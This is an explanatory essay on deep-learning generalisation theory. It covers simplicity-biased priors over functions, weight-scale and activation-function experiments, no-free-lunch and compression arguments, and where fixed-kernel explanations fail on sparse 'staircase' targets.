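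Mingard and colleagues also tested the role of complex functions by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity limit. With 100 training rows, all the learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further hardly affected the scale-1 networks, because they rarely found more complex functions. The uniform learner's error rose linearly. Classical theory predicts this linear rise, because its error bound for a class of 2^K functions is roughly K ln 2 / m, where m is the number of training examples.

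### Predicting what training finds

If training roughly follows the posterior, the prior should predict how complex the trained functions are. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, its posterior probability is therefore roughly proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)^m. There are too many functions to apply this to each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity:

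P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

The average covers the five most accurate functions found at each level. To find them, the researchers checked every function within five errors of the target and sampled others further away. The second factor depends only on the data and peaks near the target's complexity. For m = 64, it is 0.61 for a function with one wrong row and 0.08 for a function with five.

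They multiplied this factor by the measured priors for the two weight scales and compared the resulting predictions with the complexities of networks trained by adversarial SGD. The predictions captured the main differences between the scales across several targets and training set sizes. They changed little when the best one or the best fifty functions were used instead of the best five.

The agreement is rough, but it is impressive because the prediction uses no information about gradients. The prediction uses five unusually accurate functions to represent all those at their complexity level. Its formula also treats the training rows as independent draws, which gives a function with five errors an 8% chance of fitting the training set. The chance is only 3% when exactly half of the rows are in the training set. The method predicts the distribution of complexity, which is a much weaker test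 than predicting individual functions.

### The same test on images

For images, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. They used ordinary SGD and stopped when a network first reached 100% training accuracy. Test error rose with both the weight scale and the number of layers, as one would expect if the loss of simplicity bias were responsible.

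They also drew 20,000 random ten-layer networks and measured the critical sample ratio, the share of images with a close neighbour that gets a different label. Raising the weight scale from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more common. When they randomised 25% or 50% of the training labels, the more biased network lost part of its advantage, as it had on complex Boolean targets.

The second factor in the prediction can't be calculated for systems this large, so the image results show only that the trends match. Mingard, Rees and colleagues add in the study's *Supplementary Information* that, to their knowledge, complexity measures have not been compared on such images as they have on Boolean functions.

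### What the referees objected to

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee rejected the central experiment as unrealistic because nobody uses a ten-layer network with 40 units per layer on seven-bit inputs. The researchers replied by comparing their approach to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnetism that still explains how magnets behave. They argued that a small system is enough if it contains the puzzle, and that this one does because 2^64 functions fit the training set.

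They also added a test with 128-bit inputs. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, while networks with slightly larger weights did not generalise at all. This answers the objection about input size, but not the one about architecture. The referee still opposed publication, and the other two supported it.

Another referee asked what the study added to kernel theory. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods, which generalise well when a few of the kernel's leading components are enough to build the target function. The researchers replied that the theory gives a way to calculate the error but doesn't explain why a kernel suits real tasks. They said that explaining this also requires considering the functions the network could have found but didn't.

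This reply understates what kernel theory shows for Boolean inputs. The eigenvalues that Yang and Salman calculated show which functions a wide network favours and how the weight scale changes this preference. The new study adds a comparison between the strength of the preference and the number of functions it has to overcome.

The same referee noted that the main experiments covered only weight scales of 1 and above. The researchers added smaller scales and found that P(K) stayed roughly flat below 1. With ten layers, it stopped being roughly flat only at a scale of about 1.5. At very small scales, a tanh network becomes linear, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero.

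None of these settings made the bias much stronger than in a standard network, so the study shows that weakening the bias worsens generalisation, but not that its usual strength is best.

### Is the prior the only thing that changed?

Larger initial weights also give training a different starting point. ReLU networks help separate this effect from that of a changed prior, because changing their weight scale leaves the prior almost unchanged. The researchers report in their replies to the referees that larger weights made both tanh and ReLU networks generalise worse with squared-error loss, but that ReLU networks still performed well with cross-entropy loss. Changing the weight scale can therefore worsen generalisation while barely changing the prior, at least with squared error.

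The initial output scale can change how well a trained network generalises even when the prior over labels stays the same. Consider a very wide network in which only the last layer is trained, with squared error, so that gradient descent samples from a Gaussian posterior. Suppose the outputs for a training input and a test input have a correlation of 0.9, and both correct outputs are 1. After training, the test output has mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44 times the initial output scale. If that scale is 1, the test label is right 98% of the time. If it is 10, the random variation is much larger than the mean, and the label is right only 58% of the time. Sampling networks at random and keeping those that get the training label right would give the correct test label 86% of the time at either scale.

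The ReLU networks serve as a reassuring control for the main seven-bit experiments, which used cross-entropy. But large initial weights can still reduce test accuracy under cross-entropy. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR10 and two other image collections, increasing only the initial scale of the first layer. With ReLU units, test accuracy fell and then levelled off, whether the loss was cross-entropy, squared error or hinge loss. Peleg and Hein's SGD networks also did worse when they started from large weights, as described earlier.

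The usual explanation is lazy training, in which a network with large initial weights can fit the data while those weights barely move. Suppose the first-layer weights of a ReLU network are made ten times larger. For the same error signal at the output, their gradients stay the same size, so each step changes them by a tenth as much relative to their size. The second layer receives signals ten times larger, so changes to its weights affect the output more. Training then mostly reweights fixed random features, with little feature learning.

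With sine units, Mehta and colleagues found that test accuracy could fall all the way to chance while training accuracy remained perfect. Here the prior changes as well. If the units have random phases, the similarity between the hidden signals for inputs x and x' is proportional to

exp(−σ²‖x − x'‖²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the first-layer weights. At a distance of 1, this factor is 0.61 for σ = 1 and 0.0003 for σ = 4. With large weights, the hidden signals for different images are almost unrelated, so the prior approaches a uniform one and training on one image says nothing about another.

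The limited loss for ReLU and the complete failure for sine suggest that lazy training and losing the bias both harm generalisation, and that losing the bias does more damage. The prior also matters more under lazy training, because the network hardly changes the features it started with.

The evidence that the prior explains the tanh results is the ReLU control and the successful prediction of complexity from P(K), but neither is conclusive. Large weights push tanh units into their flat ranges, where gradients are small, and ReLU networks have no exact equivalent. Guess-and-check sampling at each weight scale would be a cleaner experiment because it uses no gradient steps. With 20 training rows, even a uniform prior would need only about a million draws per success.

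### When a weaker bias helps

Changing the activation function can also change the prior, even if the weight scale stays the same. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for the best activation function for each task. They represented the function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, which allows smooth, jagged or periodic shapes. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round used new initial weights and a new split of the data so that the function would also work in later training runs.

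The search barely improved image classification. Starting from a ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GELU, which many modern networks use. Starting from zero, it found a wave-like function that worked about equally well.

On other tasks, the learned functions helped more, and the networks that used them were usually more complex:

- When networks had to output the class number of an image as a quantity, such as 7 for a handwritten seven, learned activations beat ReLUs. Accuracy rose with complexity, which it did not do in ordinary classification.
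- On 16 collections of tabular data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between collections, and for some of them a low level was best.
- On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the networks rely more on them, but with enough training the networks again relied mainly on the digits.

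These results are good evidence that ReLU's bias does not suit every task, but weaker evidence that too much simplicity is always the reason. The search optimised for accuracy, not complexity, so it could have improved the networks in other ways. On one image collection, ReLU and learned activations gave different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Whether the arithmetic tasks are simple also depends on the definition. A very short program can compute modular addition, but the output jumps repeatedly as the inputs change. For this task, the search found a sine-like activation, which suits a repeating pattern. The ReLU networks may therefore have had the wrong kind of simplicity bias for the arithmetic tasks, rather than too much of it.

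Chang and colleagues found that the best strength for the bias also varies between image tasks. The table shows how the ResNet-50 version of CLIP performed after they smoothed its activation functions and trained it further. A higher simplicity ratio means a stronger bias, and the remaining rows are scores out of 100.

| | ReLU | Slightly smoother | Smoother | Smoothest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
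| CIFAR10 and two newer test sets | 90.7 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.5 | not given |
| CIFAR10 with noise, blur or fog | 79.7 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR10 altered to fool the model | 41.2 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 26.6 |

A stronger bias helped on the small CIFAR10 images, but a milder change worked better on the more detailed wildlife photographs. The smoothest version lost over a third of its accuracy against one standard method of altering images to fool a model. Results were less consistent for other attacks.

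A vision transformer, which started with a stronger simplicity bias, did best on the wildlife photographs when the researchers weakened that bias slightly, which raised its score from 35.3 to 36.7. On CIFAR10 it did best with a slightly stronger bias, but the gain was only 0.3 points, which could be noise. All these models were pretrained on a huge collection of images before the researchers changed the bias, so the experiment did not alter the prior at initialisation.

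## What does the prior leave unexplained?

Even if the prior strongly favours simple functions and training roughly follows it, a network will generalise only on data that suit the prior. Researchers use the Gaussian process limit to calculate the prior for sets of images, but this limit also leaves out feature learning, the changes training makes to a network's internal representation of its inputs.

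### No prior helps on every target

In the 1990s Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved "no-free-lunch" theorems about learning. Averaged over all possible targets with two labels, every learning method is 50% accurate on unseen inputs. This follows from the counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues, because at any unseen input, half of the targets that fit the training set give one label and half give the other.

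In the earlier perceptron example, the probability of predicting 1 for the unseen input 01 was 3/4. Of the eight targets that agree with the single training example, four output 1 on this input and four output 0. The prediction is right with probability 3/4 for the first four and 1/4 for the others, which averages to 1/2.

A preference for simple functions therefore helps only if real targets are simple more often than a uniform draw would make them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they are, and that the no-free-lunch average consists almost entirely of incompressible targets that nobody meets in practice. They support this with a version of the theorem based on compression:

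1. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of q can encode that label in −log2 q bits. If its average cross-entropy loss is CE, it encodes n labels in n·CE/ln 2 bits.
2. Anyone who has the inputs can recover the labels from this code and a description of the classifier, which takes K bits plus a small overhead.
3. Random labels from C classes almost certainly need about n log2 C bits, however one encodes them.

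Together these give, for random labels,

CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K + overhead)

To halve the loss of a coin toss on 10,000 random labels from two classes, a classifier needs a description of about 5,000 bits, because it has to store the labels. This is consistent with the network that Zhang and colleagues trained to memorise random labels for CIFAR10. Those labels take about 166,000 bits, and the network's weights take about 53 million bits, at 32 bits each.

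The same reasoning can be used to test whether the labels in real data are random. At most one labelling in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits, so a saving of even 100 bits practically rules out uniformly random labels. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular data sets, then compressed the networks and used them to encode the labels. On most of the data sets, this encoding took far fewer bits than listing the labels directly, even counting the compressed network and the code to unpack it.

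They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed to detect local patterns, which such images don't contain, yet they generalised well. Bounds on the test error, calculated from the networks' compressed size, came close to the measured error. This suggests that real data sets from unrelated fields share some structure that networks can use. Networks aren't necessarily the best choice for such data, though, since decision trees generally beat ordinary networks on tabular data in the experiments of Teney and colleagues.

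### Is "simple" just another word for "learnable"?

The fact that the labels are compressible answers the objection from the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't show that the data are simple in the sense that the prior favours. The evidence that they are compressible comes from trained networks, on data sets that people use as benchmarks partly because some method can learn them. If "simple" only means "what networks learn well", then it is circular to say that networks learn these data well because the data are simple.

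This objection does not apply to part of the evidence, because a short description of the labels shows that they are compressible, whichever method found it. But compressibility is not enough for a network to learn a target. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers and nearly all other standard architectures do a limited amount of computation per input, so they can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

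*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) shows this mismatch in the discrete network described earlier, in which each hidden unit computes one AND in an OR of ANDs. Parity has a short program but needs a long expression in this network. In the seven-bit experiments that Mingard describes, the researchers trained the network with a random walk through weight space that approximately samples from the posterior. Given enough examples, the network learned the parity of up to four chosen bits. It never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven bits. For all seven, more training data made its predictions worse, probably because each new example has the opposite label to every unseen input that differs from it by one bit.

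Mingard discusses a more general objection from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Guarantees for compressible hypotheses hold because there are few short codes, so they would still hold if a coding scheme gave its short codes to complicated functions. A good compression bound therefore shows that the data suit the coding scheme, which need not match any ordinary idea of simplicity.

To avoid circular reasoning, one has to measure the match between prior and target without training a network. This is possible for very wide networks, because the kernel splits into components that the network favours to different degrees. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) calculated how much of each target lay in the kernel's leading components in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. Their calculation correctly predicted that fixed-kernel methods would do much better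 on CIFAR-10 than on a set of artificial functions described below.

That makes the claim testable, but it doesn't explain why image labels fall in the leading components. One explanation is that natural images vary smoothly and their informative details are local, which suits convolutional kernels. Another is that the match between architectures and data may come partly from researchers discarding designs that didn't work over several decades. Such selection needs little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could compare 100 million designs on 20,000 held-out examples and still, with 99% confidence, expect the best one's accuracy on new data to be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out accuracy.

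### The preferred function changes with the amount of data

Even when the true rule is simple, the training data may allow a simpler one that is nearly as accurate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network picks the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of d bits per label still to encode, the total for N examples is

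L + N × d

With few examples, the cost of describing the rule dominates and a crude rule wins. With many, accuracy matters more. A complex rule overtakes a simple one when

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex)

One experiment tested this on coloured handwritten digits, with the task of telling whether a digit was 5 or more. In one version, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Relying on colour leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode, while relying on shape leaves none. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 2,500 examples.

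One can describe the same switch in terms of the prior. A network that relies on colour and still fits every training label must memorise the exceptions, which adds 0.81 bits of complexity per example. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's prior probability, every new example multiplies the probability of "colour plus exceptions" by about 0.57. The probability of the shape rule doesn't change, so the shape rule eventually becomes more probable.

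In another version, more data made the networks less reliable. The shape now agreed with the label only 85% of the time, and colour alone did not predict the label. A strip of pixels indicated which of two colour codes applied, but a network had to memorise 100 different patterns to use it. With moderate amounts of data the networks relied on shape. With more data they switched to colour and the strip, a rule that would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns. A preference for simplicity can therefore protect against a fragile rule or lead to one, depending on whether the fragile rule is the simpler one.

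When Marty and colleagues varied the noise and the number of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because a network can use two features at once.

The prediction's success doesn't remove the circularity. L is the total excess loss that networks of the same kind accumulate before learning a feature, when trained on data in which only that feature is informative, so "simple" here means "quick to learn". The prediction still has content, because it uses separate measurements of each feature to predict what happens when the features compete. But L depends on the whole training method, not just the prior at initialisation, and it can't explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape.

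### Networks whose features can change

In the standard infinite-width limit, the kernel fixes how similar any two inputs are. After training on m examples, the average prediction for a new input x has the form

f(x) = a_1 K(x_1, x) + … + a_m K(x_m, x)

The training labels affect only the coefficients a_i, and the same is true for the neural tangent kernel. A network of ordinary size can also change its hidden layers during training, so that inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways get similar representations. Even in infinitely wide networks, these representations change if the weights and learning rates are scaled differently, but then no fixed kernel describes the network.

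On common image tasks, the fixed kernel loses little. In the MNIST comparison described earlier, the accuracies of the Gaussian process and the trained network were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Mingard also compared a convolutional network with two layers on CIFAR-10, reduced to two classes. The Gaussian process scored 83.9% and the trained network 85.3%. (The thesis labels these figures as errors, but errors that high would be far worse than guessing.)

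Although the gap was small, it was much larger on two of the test images, which the Gaussian process misclassified about 75% of the time and the trained network only about 5%. Mingard concludes that the network had learned features that the Bayesian prior lacks.

Another of Mingard's experiments shows that a gap of this kind doesn't always come from feature learning. For a five-layer tanh network with very large initial weights, a typical function drawn from the Gaussian process posterior misclassified 41% of MNIST test images. Averaging the posterior's outputs before assigning labels cut the error to 10%, with no change in the features. Networks trained with Adam behaved more like this average than like individual draws.

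### A target that fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently

The difference can be enormous when the label depends on a few of many inputs. Göring and colleagues used 30 input bits, each −1 or 1, and a target that depends on only eight of them. With the letters a to h for those eight bits, it is

y = a + ab + abc + cd + ade + f + ag + abcdfgh

In this order, each term contains exactly one bit that hasn't appeared before. Functions like this are called staircases. Gradient training can learn them because a and f each correlate with the output on their own, and once the network responds to a, ab becomes easier to detect, and so on up to the last term.

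When trained on roughly 1,000 or more examples, a network with four hidden layers had a test error orders of magnitude lower than its own tangent kernel did. A wider version trained on 20,000 examples reached a test loss of about 2 × 10^-7.

A dimension count shows that this advantage isn't due to a poor choice of kernel:

1. With m examples, the kernel's prediction is a combination of m functions, K(x_1, x) to K(x_m, x). These do not depend on the labels.
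2. There are 2,035,800 products of seven bits out of 30, all uncorrelated with one another. Combinations of m functions can capture, on average, at most m/2,035,800 of the variance of such a product.
3. Suppose the kernel method gets all products of up to three bits for free, which adds 4,526 functions. With 20,000 examples, it still captures on average at most 1.2% of the target's last term.

The last term has a variance of 1, so the squared error of any fixed kernel, averaged over the possible positions of the relevant bits, is at least 0.98. Reducing the average error to 0.5 would take at least a million examples. A kernel designed around the right eight bits would do far better, but designing it requires knowing those bits in advance.

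CIFAR-10 looks quite different. Göring and colleagues found that a residual network and its tangent kernel performed similarly up to about 10,000 training images.

### Is the prior at fault, or only its approximation?

The staircase rules out an explanation based on a fixed kernel, but a finite network's prior over functions need not have this limitation, because sampling random networks until one fits the data also selects hidden weights that suit the data. The narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, which doesn't involve a kernel, guarantees that networks sampled this way generalise once the training set is large enough relative to the size of the small network that generated the labels.

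The discrete Boolean network shows that useful features can form without gradients. When the target was the parity of four bits, the random walk found sparse weights that reflected its structure. With weight decay it reached perfect test accuracy, and the hidden units then matched the eight ANDs in the shortest expression for the function. Weight decay adds a further preference for functions with short expressions, a factor of about e^(−λK) for a shortest expression of length K and a decay of strength λ. This preference isn't part of the prior at initialisation, and Mingard accepts that the prior does not capture the whole bias of the system.

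For the CIFAR-10 network, the comparison can't separate the effect of gradient training from that of finite width. Random sampling of finite networks would separate them, but it is far too slow for training sets of that size.

Feature learning isn't a complete explanation either. Göring and colleagues tested several measures of how much a network's representation changes in training, and most failed to distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on shuffled ones. The change in the tangent kernel did distinguish them on the staircase task, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference while hardly affecting the test error. A measure that compared the learned features with the true target did track the error, but calculating it requires knowing the target. So a theory of generalisation also needs to explain why training finds useful features.

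### First-order and second-order questions

The researchers who proposed the prior as an explanation intend it to explain only why large networks generalise at all. In their 2025 study of the weight scale, Mingard and colleagues call this the first-order question and trace it to the statistician Leo Breiman, who raised it in 1995. They treat the effects of architecture, tuning and altered training images as part of a second-order question, which is how to improve a network that already generalises.

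Kernel methods provide a good argument for this division. Like neural networks, Gaussian processes and other kernel methods can memorise random labels, yet they generalise on MNIST and CIFAR10. Their features are fixed, so feature learning can't be what keeps them from overfitting. A shared bias towards simple functions could explain why both kernel methods and neural networks generalise.

The prior explains what neural networks have in common with kernel methods, but not why networks do better. Mingard and colleagues largely accept this. They expect feature learning to be important in explaining why networks outperform other methods on large data sets, and think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

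The division between first-order and second-order questions also depends on the task. Feature learning is a second-order matter for CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 images, because a fixed kernel does about as well. But it is part of the first-order question for the last term of the staircase function, where it determines whether a network with 20,000 examples generalises at all. The concession therefore matters little for the image tasks on which researchers have mostly tested the prior, but a lot for tasks where a network must discover which few of its many inputs are relevant. It is hard to tell how much of language modelling belongs in the second group, because the kernel calculations that would show this are impractical at that scale.
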